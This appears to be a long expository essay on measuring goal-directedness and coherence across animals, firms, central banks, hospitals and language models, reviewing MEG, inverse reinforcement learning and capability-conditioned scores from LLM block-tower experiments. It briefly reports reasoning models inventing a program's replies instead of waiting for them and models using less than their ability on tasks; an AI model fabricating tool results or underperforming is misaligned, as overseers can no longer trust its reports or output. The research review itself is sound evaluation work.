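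Hunger is the most obvious reason for such changes in animals. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik (2004) trained starlings to choose between food sources and found that adding an inferior option changed the birds' preferences between the others. Researchers had taken such results as a sign of irrationality. But the extra option also changed how much the birds had eaten, and the effect went away when the experimenters removed that difference, so the birds had chosen sensibly given how hungry they were. The same concern applies to the slime moulds, the jays and the Danish coffee drinkers, but less to a language model that answers each question with no memory of earlier ones.

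Learning can also make choices inconsistent. A bee that discovers on its tenth visit that the deep flowers hold more nectar will contradict its first nine choices. A test that penalises this gives higher scores to entities that don't learn. To avoid the problem, experimenters can train the animal beforehand or withhold the results of each round until the end, as Choi and colleagues did. Neither is possible with a firm, because it learns about its market all the time.

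The tests also depend on the experimenter describing the options as the entity sees them. A model that always picks the first answer is in effect choosing between "first" and "second", and its preferences are perfectly consistent when the options are described that way. The capuchins' aversion to a shrinking portion is ambiguous in the same way. Redescribing the options can explain away any cycle, as with the rat's corners, but an observer who never allows it will count as an error any concern the experimenter didn't think of.

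Finally, consistency puts almost no limit on what an entity is consistent about. A machine that always chooses the option whose name comes first in the alphabet will never produce a cycle. Andrews warns that an AI system could satisfy all the axioms with terrible beliefs and aims. The models that Wang and colleagues tested preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, but this preference may be stable without being something the models would work to satisfy. In each trial, the experimenter offered two options and the model chose one. An entity that plans for years to get what it ranks highest could show the same ranking in such choices as one that does nothing until asked.

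## How well a goal predicts behaviour

To find out whether an entity works for what it ranks highest, an observer has to decide when its behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a criterion in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he called something an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. He added that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of whoever is predicting its behaviour.

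Treating something as if it had a goal helps predict some things more than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating when it's too cold", and the goal, "keep the room at the set temperature", are about equally simple. The mechanical description of a Go-playing neural network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. This is true even of a network that picks its moves without looking ahead, so a goal can help predict the behaviour of something that does no planning.

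### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantified Dennett's idea as *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how much better a goal predicts an entity's actions than random choice does. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Its goal gives a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

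The goal alone does not predict what the mouse will do, because a mouse can be good or bad at getting cheese. The calculation therefore considers every possible level of success. Many policies can reach the same level. A mouse could succeed 80 per cent of the time by moving towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides, or by always succeeding on the left and 60 per cent of the time on the right. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues keep only the most random policy that reaches it (the one with the highest entropy), which here is the policy with probability 0.8 on both sides. Choosing any other policy would mean assuming something about the mouse, such as a fondness for the left, that doesn't follow from the goal and the level of success.

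For a single decision d in a situation s, these most random policies all have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the average utility of choosing d in s, and β is a *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the choice is uniformly random. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably, and if β is negative it favours the worst. In the example, the probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2.

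The next task is to find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse. A policy that moves towards the cheese with probability q gets a score equal to the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q).

This score is highest at q = 0.8, where it equals −0.50. In general, the best predictor is the policy with the same average success as the entity. Uniform guessing gives each direction a probability of 1/2 and scores ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best policy predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so the MEG is 0.69 nats.

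With several decisions D, the calculation adds up the improvement over guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_maxent(D | what the entity observes) − ln(1/number of options) ) ],

where the maximum is over all the most random policies π_maxent for the goal U, and E_π is the average over the entity's actual behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the result as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 nats, each run multiplies the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis by about 1.2 on average, so ten runs turn even odds into about 7 to 1.

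A mouse doesn't score well just for being predictable. If it always goes left, it finds the cheese half the time, so the best available q is 0.5 and its MEG for cheese is zero.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, which matters because utility has no natural unit. If we fixed β at 1 for a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average logarithm would be −0.13, and doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018 even though the mouse did nothing different. MEG avoids this by refitting β, so doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

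The score is also zero for any goal that the entity cannot affect, because every policy then does equally well and the most random policy is uniform guessing. A mouse, for example, scores zero for any goal about tomorrow's weather.

### When the goal is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in a permitted class and take the highest score. For the mouse, if utility may depend only on whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or neither matters. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and search for the one with the highest score. The search can miss that function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

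The score depends heavily on which utility functions are allowed. If utility can depend on the entity's own actions, every policy that involves no randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore restrict utility to chosen variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

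Both versions of the measure were tested in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The entity has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it upwards. One experiment started with the best policy and made a growing share of its moves random. With 10 per cent random moves, the policy scored 2.4 for the real goal and 26.1 for the best goal the search could find. With 50 per cent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and both approached zero as the share increased further.

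The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably comes from how MEG models mistakes. Its formula makes mistakes rarer when they lose more reward, but this entity made random moves just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The entity's average reward would then be low, and a policy that matches a low reward is not far from random guessing. The search could find a goal for which the random moves lose less reward.

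In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the real goal was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Scores were lower for the wider goals because more policies do well by chance, which makes doing well weaker evidence of a goal. But the scores with an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its path better than the real goal did.

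MEG also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an entity can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as highly for goals about the intermediate outcome as for goals about the distant one. For example, if a firm's decisions affect its profit only through its revenue and costs, a firm that pursues profit scores at least as highly for some goal about revenue and costs as it does for profit. This helps an observer who can't wait years for the final outcome, but it also means that a high score does not show what the entity ultimately wants.

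### Why the scores of unlike entities are hard to compare

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets a MEG of 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that always reaches it. MEG's scale invariance includes multiplication by negative numbers, so wanting cheese and wanting to avoid it count as the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the entity does worse than random choice, which gives the fleeing mouse −0.69. Without that correction, a company that reliably lost money could score as highly for pursuing profit as one that reliably made it.

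The other difficulty is that the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. It is the sum of ln(number of options) over all decisions, which is 0.69 for one two-way choice and 69 for a hundred. A mouse that makes a hundred such choices and gets 80 per cent of them right scores 19, far more than the 0.69 for a mouse that makes one such choice and always gets it right. So an observer who records more of an entity's decisions will give it a higher score.

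Dividing by the maximum only partly solves the problem. With two options, an entity that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69, or 28 per cent. With ten options, the same success rate scores 1.36 out of 2.30, or 59 per cent, if the mistakes are spread evenly. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, since it is harder to pick one option in ten by luck. But as a measure of coherence, it favours entities with more options, such as a ministry compared with a mouse. Success also depends on ability, which the measure doesn't separate from pursuit of the goal.

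### Comparing a goal with a mechanical rule

MEG uses random choice as its baseline, so the maze rat that always turns left out of habit gets the maximum score of 2.08 for the goal of finding food, even though "it turns left" predicts its behaviour just as well.

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules of this kind. They call an entity a *device* if we describe it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that it tries to achieve. They start with equal odds for the two kinds of description and update them by Bayes' rule:

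P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the permitted goals, and M_d is the same average over the permitted mechanical rules. In the general version, a description ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits reduce a goal's weight about a thousandfold, and contrived goals get almost no weight.

The experiments used a simpler version, in which a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four balloons. The only permitted goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, each weighted equally, and the agent could make mistakes. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives −ln of the probability that each description assigned to the path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

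| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. But the probability of an agent also rounds to 1 for the roundabout path to the blue balloon. With enough observation, this probability usually approaches 0 or 1, so it indicates whether a goal is the better description rather than how coherently the entity pursues it. Random moves are attributed to a device with probability 0.92, though neither description predicts them well.

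The penalty for complexity is harder to apply in general. A program that contains a goal and a planner is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so the shortest mechanical description is longer than the goal-based one by at most roughly the length of the planner. The observer can prevent this by penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But the calculation doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty on goals. The choice of penalty is a judgement, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

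### What worms seem to want

Biologists can apply similar reasoning to animals through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used the inverse method on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that remembers the temperature at which it grew up. They raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, then placed them on plates warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour.

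The researchers allowed the worms' goal to depend on only two things, the current temperature and how fast it was changing. They left out position because a worm has no way of knowing where it is on the plate. They then assumed that

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s)·exp(v(s′)),

where s is the worm's current state and s′ the next one, p is the probability of that change if the worm simply kept going in roughly the same direction, and v is the value of the new state. The baseline is therefore inertia, which is more realistic for a worm than uniform random choice.

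For fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured getting warmer below that temperature and getting cooler above it. They also tended to follow lines of equal temperature. Starved worms avoided 20°C and seemed to use only the temperature, not its rate of change.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also checked whether the patterns they found in the worms' tracks could be due to overfitting or chance. For the fed worms, a model using both temperature and its rate of change was significantly better than one using temperature alone at predicting movements it had not been fitted to. When they shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times to imitate worms with no strategy, they found no patterns as strong as the real ones. These checks avoid some of the circularity of inferring a goal from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

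The method assigns the worms a goal but not a coherence score. We also can't use it to tell whether they want warmth for its own sake or because it was once a sign of food, since food, which was absent from the plate, was not among the permitted goals.

### What the Federal Reserve seems to want

Economists use the same approach when they estimate a central bank's objectives from its interest rates. Dennis (2004), in *The Policy Preferences of the U.S. Federal Reserve*, assumed that the US central bank set rates as well as it could between 1982 and mid-2000, and asked what it must have wanted. He allowed three aims: to keep inflation π near a target π\*, to keep output near the economy's capacity, and to avoid abrupt changes in the interest rate i. The bank minimises a sum over present and future quarters, with later quarters counting slightly less, of

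(π − π\*)² + λy² + ν(change in i)²,

where y is the gap between output and capacity, and λ and ν are the weights on output and on steady interest rates relative to inflation.

Dennis estimated an inflation target of 1.38 per cent and a weight on steady interest rates of 4.5, with a standard error of 1.7. The weight on output was 2.9, with a standard error of 5.7. He concluded that the Fed probably did not care about output in itself and responded to it because it helps predict inflation. Other studies he cites put the weight on output near zero, but his own estimate is too imprecise to support his conclusion, since it is compatible with both zero and a weight several times that on inflation.

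Dennis also compared the goal with mechanical rules, as Orseau and colleagues do. A Taylor-type rule sets the interest rate by a fixed formula from inflation, the output gap and the previous rate. The model with a goal fitted the data better than this rule by 3.8 nats, although it had one fewer adjustable number. A looser formula fitted better than the goal by 7.5 nats, but it had ten adjustable numbers and the goal had three. After allowing for this extra flexibility, he could reject the hypothesis of optimal policy at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level. The goal therefore summarises the Fed's decisions well, though probably not completely.

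Researchers who allow for the same aims can still estimate very different weights for them. Dennis estimates that the Fed puts a weight of 2.9 on output and 4.5 on steady interest rates. He compares these with 0.488 and 0.837 from Ozlale, who measured the output gap differently, and with 0.00125 and 0.0085 from Favero and Rovelli, who assumed that the Fed looks only a year ahead.

Other researchers have modelled the Fed with different aims or a different way of weighing them. *Taking the Fed at its Word* estimated the Fed's objectives from the sentiment that policymakers expressed in internal meetings, without using their decisions. It put the inflation target at about 1.5 per cent for 2000 to 2011, close to Dennis's figure, but found that the stock market, which Dennis had not included, also mattered a great deal. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Asymmetries in federal reserve objectives*, found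 that policymakers' projections do not fit the usual squared penalties, which treat inflation above and below the target as equally bad.

In *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025) kept Dennis's three aims but let the Fed's attitude to risk change over time. They inferred that attitude from each quarter's interest rate and found that the Fed was mostly relaxed about bad outcomes, with some stricter periods. This may be a fair description, but a good fit is weak evidence of coherence if the observer can infer a new attitude for every decision, because few decisions will then look inconsistent.

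### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Dennett draws a similar contrast about belief in *True Believers*, between the view that having a belief is an objective internal matter, like having a virus, and the view that it is more like having style or talent.

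Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid without cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, which they say makes the definition too permissive. But MEG gives every behaviour a score of zero in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, so the mouse may still have a goal, and an observer could test for one by putting cheese in the grid.

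The question of how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If all three goals predict the same moves in every situation observed, they get the same score. Further experiments can separate them, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

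They also imagine two mice that can see each other's moves, so that the best move for each depends on what the other will do. MEG treats everything outside the entity as a fixed environment. This works if the other mouse has stable habits, but not if each adapts to the other. The same problem arises with central banks, because households and firms try to anticipate what they will do. Dennis used a model in which households and firms do not look ahead, partly because a model in which they do is much harder to estimate.

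An observer's choices can change the result. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues compared the best policy for a two-square goal with the best policy for a four-square goal. The two-square policy scored higher when they used the real goals (21.4 against 18.9) but lower when they let the search choose the goal (32.1 against 35.4). Orseau and colleagues tested a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When they allowed agents to change goals, the agent description fitted much better than the device description (30.3 against 64.5, where lower is better). When they didn't, the agent description's figure rose to 92.1, so the triangle counted as a device.

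This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that a score depends on more than the entity. As with Abel and colleagues' reference frames, some choices are still worse than others, and new observations can show this. For example, someone who thought fed worms respond only to temperature, and not to how it is changing, would predict their movements less well.

In *The intentional stance*, Dennett answers the charge of observer-dependence by imagining a Martian who predicts human behaviour from physics alone. The Martian is astonished when an Earthling, who knows almost nothing about the physical details, correctly predicts that a person who has got out of a car to buy a bottle will get back in. Dennett concludes that there are patterns in human affairs that survive a great many physical variations, and that the Martian misses them. If he is right, these patterns exist whether or not an observer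 looks for them.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using these measures as practical tools, as long as users state their modelling assumptions clearly. For Dennis's inflation target of 1.38 per cent, those assumptions would include how much the Fed discounts the future. When he varied this discount over a plausible range, the target moved between 1.33 and 1.56 per cent, and the weight on steady interest rates ranged from 1.7 to 6.6.

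## How much of its ability an entity uses

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may search for cheese as hard as it can and still find less than a keen-nosed mouse that hardly tries. The keen-nosed mouse would get the higher MEG. Another family of measures compares what an entity achieved with what it could have achieved, so a weak entity that uses all its ability can score higher than a strong one that uses little.

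### Dividing by what was possible

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an entity's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score, *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*, is

(actual return − random return) / (best return possible at that capability − random return).

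The return is the total reward the entity earns in a task, averaged over many attempts. The random return is what it would earn by choosing every action at random. A score of 1 means the entity used all of its ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the observer underestimated the entity's ability.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are 5.5, 6.0, 8.0, 8.8 and 9.2 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The tallest tower is 18.0 cm, but the entity can't measure the blocks perfectly, so its best efforts would average 17.6 cm. If its towers actually average 16.3 cm, its score is

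(16.3 − 15.0) / (17.6 − 15.0) = 1.3 / 2.6 = 0.5.

Another entity is much worse at measuring and could average at most 16.0 cm. Its towers average 15.9 cm. They are shorter than the first entity's, but its score is 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9.

Subtracting the random return makes a large difference. Without the subtraction, the first entity would score 16.3 / 17.6 = 0.93, and most of that score would reflect height that any two blocks would have provided.

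The score becomes unstable when an entity can do little better than chance. If its best efforts would average 15.1 cm, an error of 0.1 cm in its actual average changes the score by 1. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and suggest that taking capability into account could deal with such cases. The stone's best return equals its random return, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined, and that seems right for something that can't do anything.

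### Towers of blocks

Nobody can observe the best possible return directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing skills separately. They put language models in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. With one reading of each block, an 8.0 cm block looks taller than an 8.8 cm block about one time in four. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about one time in fifty.

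To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it the sole task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation takes a set of blocks, adds one of the recorded errors to each true height, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records their true combined height. For example, if the errors make the 8.0 cm block look taller than the 8.8 cm one, the simulated tower is 17.2 cm instead of 18.0 cm. The average of these heights estimates what the model would achieve if it measured as well during the tower task as it did when measuring was its only task.

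The experiments included three other tasks. In the first, the models were given the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. Five blocks can be divided into two towers in 15 ways, and separate tests measured how many of these a model could list, how accurately it calculated the towers' heights and whether it could pick the best division. The second task also required the model to build the towers move by move, while the program sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the third, the model had to do all of this without being given the heights.

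Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times using three, four and five blocks. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores therefore describe an older generation of models.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

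A model's score did not depend only on how well it did the task. No model built the two towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 on that task because they built about as well during the full task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models at the full task.

Models also tend to do worse as a conversation gets longer, which could explain the drop. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the drop. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled with long conversations in some settings.

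A reader in *GDM paper*, a forum thread about the study, put the two best models above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent, and concluded that the test was mostly saturated. If so, it could reveal little about whether later models are more goal-directed. Harder tasks could solve this, but an observer would have to be able to divide them into skills and calculate the combined result.

### Encouragement and persistence

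If the shortfall comes from a lack of effort, encouragement should reduce it. In the first tower task, Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Both effects were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model's results stayed far below the simulated best, which seems inconsistent with its near-perfect average unless most of the gap was on the larger sets of blocks.

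Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in five models of about the same age. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or its effort futile reliably lowered the quality of its work, as judged by another language model. Promises and threats helped some models and not others. The models' own ratings of their motivation correlated with performance at 0.33 to 0.41. But those ratings rose both with how capable the models said they were and with how interesting they said the task was, so the correlation doesn't separate willingness from ability.

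Everitt and colleagues also compared their score with two tests of persistence. In the first, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and could give up or start again. Models with higher scores tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. These were three of the eight models tested, so the trend is based on five models at most.

The second test measured how many readings a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Ranking the models by their median number of readings gave the same order as ranking them by score, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count can reflect a loop rather than persistence.

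### Is combining skills a skill?

The ratio counts any gap between separate skills and the full task as a failure to pursue the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is fair only if the model understands how the skills fit together. They read the records of the runs and found that models nearly always had the right plan, though in the three tasks with two towers, every model needed a hint that its first idea might not be the best.

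A model can have the right plan and still be unable to carry out its parts together. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Press and colleagues in which language models often answered every part of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. This gap did not shrink in larger models, because they improved faster at the parts than at combining them. In its own tests, the paper traces failures to act on correct knowledge to several causes, including trouble combining facts and distraction by irrelevant cues. The ratio counts both against the model, although distraction is close to what people mean by a lack of focus, while trouble combining facts looks like a missing ability.

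Knowing when to stop gathering evidence may also be a skill. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write documentation, suggests this as one explanation for its results and cites a finding that, in 76.5 per cent of attempts, search agents answered before they had enough evidence. Several agents in *MNIST-PRO* (2026) also decided too early when they could see only part of a handwritten digit at a time, perhaps because the shapes were familiar. An agent that stops because it wrongly thinks it has seen enough is making an error of judgement rather than holding back effort. But such errors don't fully explain the block experiments, because the same models took more readings when they had nothing else to do, and Gemini 1.5 Pro stated that it should take more.

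Reasoning before acting can narrow the gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognised that a task needed an external tool and whether they then used one. It took the share of tasks in which a model recognised the need but failed to act, and subtracted the share in which it acted correctly without recognising the need. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of the model Qwen3 and 1.96 for a version that reasons first. This fits either explanation, since reasoning takes extra effort and is also a way of putting facts together.

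Looking inside a model may help to distinguish a lack of ability from a weak pursuit of the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids that it could see in full. They compared its moves with the best route, not with what the model was capable of, and its accuracy fell as the grids became larger and had more walls. They could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted that map. Some wrong turns may therefore have come from a poor map rather than a weak pursuit of the goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Poor navigation is a less convincing explanation for this behaviour.

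The estimate of ability can also be too low. Everitt and colleagues assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, but a model that could take as many readings as it liked and stopped after three had probably not shown how accurate it could be. If the entity in the example measured just as carelessly in isolation, its estimated best would fall from 17.6 to 16.3 cm and its score would rise from 0.5 to 1. The number of readings is an awkward check on the ratio because more readings in isolation count as greater persistence but also raise the estimate of the model's ability, which lowers its score if its towers stay the same.

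### Hospitals and their peers

Economists usually estimate what an organisation could achieve from what similar organisations do achieve. *Technical efficiency* compares an organisation's output with the most it could have produced from the same inputs, such as a hospital's staff and beds. *Data envelopment analysis* estimates that maximum from the best performers in a group. *Ownership and technical efficiency of hospitals*, a study from Ghana, credits Farrell with the idea of technical efficiency and Charnes with developing it into data envelopment analysis.

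The method gives each hospital the score

(u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ + …) / (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …),

where the ys are its outputs, the xs are its inputs, and the us and vs are weights. As *Association Between Hospital Efficiency and Quality of Care Among Fee-for-Service Medicare Beneficiaries* sets out, the calculation picks the weights that make the hospital's score as high as possible, provided that the same weights don't give any hospital in the group a score above 1. A hospital that specialises in outpatients can therefore put most of the weight on outpatients.

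Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the same number of staff and treat the following numbers of patients a day. Hospital D, with the same number of staff, joins the comparison later.

| Hospital | Inpatients | Outpatients | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 50 | 50 | – | 1 |

A hospital that ran half its staff like A and half like B would treat 25 inpatients and 25 outpatients. C treats 20 of each, so its score is 80 per cent. Adding D to the group lowers that score to 40 per cent, although nothing at C has changed. Before D joined, A and B looked fully efficient only because no other hospital in the group did better. If every hospital in a country underperforms to the same degree, the method can't detect it.

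This makes real scores hard to compare. *Inefficiency of public hospitals* covers 43 hospitals in an Italian region. In 2018, 28 of them scored 1, and the average for all 43 was 0.976. In *Technical efficiency of ghanaian health facilities before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 59 of 151 facilities scored 1 in 2020, and the average was about 0.73. The Italian hospitals were on average closer to the best in their group than the Ghanaian facilities were to the best in theirs, but they did not necessarily use more of their ability. Neither average accounts for a baseline, so both correspond to the 0.93 in the block example, not the 0.5.

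Scores can also change greatly from year to year. One of the Italian hospitals fell from 1 to 0.74 between 2018 and 2019. Its staff may have worked less hard, but the score could also have fallen because fewer patients came or other hospitals improved.

The analyst must also decide whether to allow for size. In *Technical and scale efficiency of public community hospitals in Eritrea*, Denden hospital scores 0.279 if the analyst expects hospitals of every size to get the same output from each unit of input, but 1 if the analyst allows for differences in scale. The lower figure may be useful to a ministry deciding whether to merge hospitals, but the higher one seems a fairer measure of how well Denden's staff use what they have.

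### Animals at a food patch

Biologists who study foraging can calculate an animal's best possible return from theory instead of estimating it from the animal's peers. Their best-known tool is the *marginal value theorem*, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. An animal picking berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties, but moving to another bush takes time. To collect food at the highest average rate, the animal should leave when its rate in the bush falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* lists applications beyond feeding, such as how long males should spend mating and when a virus should burst out of a bacterium.

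Suppose an animal picks 10√t berries from a bush in t minutes and the next bush is 4 minutes away. Its average rate is 10√t/(t + 4), which is highest when t is 4. It then gets 20 berries every 8 minutes, or 2.5 a minute, and it leaves each bush just as its picking rate there falls to 2.5 a minute. An animal that stays for 9 minutes gets 30 berries every 13 minutes, or 2.3 a minute. It stays more than twice as long as it should but still collects food at 92 per cent of the best rate. A score based on time would make this animal look much less coherent than a score based on food would.

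*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies comparing animals' behaviour with the theorem's exact predictions. The two differed in 23 studies, and in 19 the animals mostly stayed too long. Bluegill sunfish, for example, stayed on average between 4 and 157 per cent longer than predicted. In one of the exceptions, 11 of 12 starlings stayed as long as predicted.

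Rats also overstayed in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*. The best time to stay in a patch was 89 seconds when travel between patches was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and the rats exceeded it in every condition. Their early visits were near or below the best length, but visits grew longer during a session, in some conditions to nearly double the best length. The rats may have stayed longer because they became less hungry. Nonacs cites an experiment in which blue jays overstayed more when the researchers had fed them beforehand.

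If animals were simply bad at judging when to leave, we would expect them to leave too early about as often as too late. Nonacs concluded that the theorem was incomplete and used simulations to test whether predators could explain the pattern. In the simulations, a predator might be hiding in a patch, so the patch became safer the longer an animal stayed without being attacked. Moving to another patch was also dangerous. The best strategy for survival took account of these risks and the animal's energy reserves, and it involved longer stays than the theorem predicts.

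In Nonacs's simulations, animals that followed Charnov's marginal value theorem achieved only 21 per cent of the survival fitness of those using the best strategy. When Nonacs changed the risks to match the theorem's assumptions, the figure was 98 per cent. An observer who counted only food would therefore give a perfect score to an animal that was likely to die early, and a lower score to one that was better at surviving.

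Everitt and colleagues recognise a similar problem with language models. A model may stop measuring blocks because its developers trained it to keep its answers short or finish promptly. Its score then shows only how far it pursued the goal of building the tower.

Adding such drawbacks to the calculation makes the optimum more realistic, but an observer who can add any drawback can make any behaviour look optimal, so each one needs its own evidence. According to Nonacs, experiments showed that kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used food patches less when predation risk was higher, which is independent evidence that those animals give up food for safety. Researchers could vary how much a language model pays for each reading and see whether it takes more readings when they are free.

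## Whether repeated failures are alike

An entity that achieves half of what it could may fall short in the same way every time or differently each time. A mouse that always runs to the corner where the cheese was last week seems to have a goal, while a mouse that runs somewhere new on every trial may have none. Researchers can look for this difference by giving an entity the same task many times and comparing its failures.

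### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose two kitchen scales weigh a 1,000 g bag of flour many times. One reads 1,030 g every time, and the other reads 970 g half the time and 1,030 g the other half. Both are 30 g out on every weighing, so each has an average squared error of 900 g². But only the second scale's errors cancel out on average, because the first makes the same error every time.

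Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the *bias-variance decomposition*. If y is the right answer and f is the answer on a given attempt, then

average of (f − y)² = (average f − y)² + average of (f − average f)².

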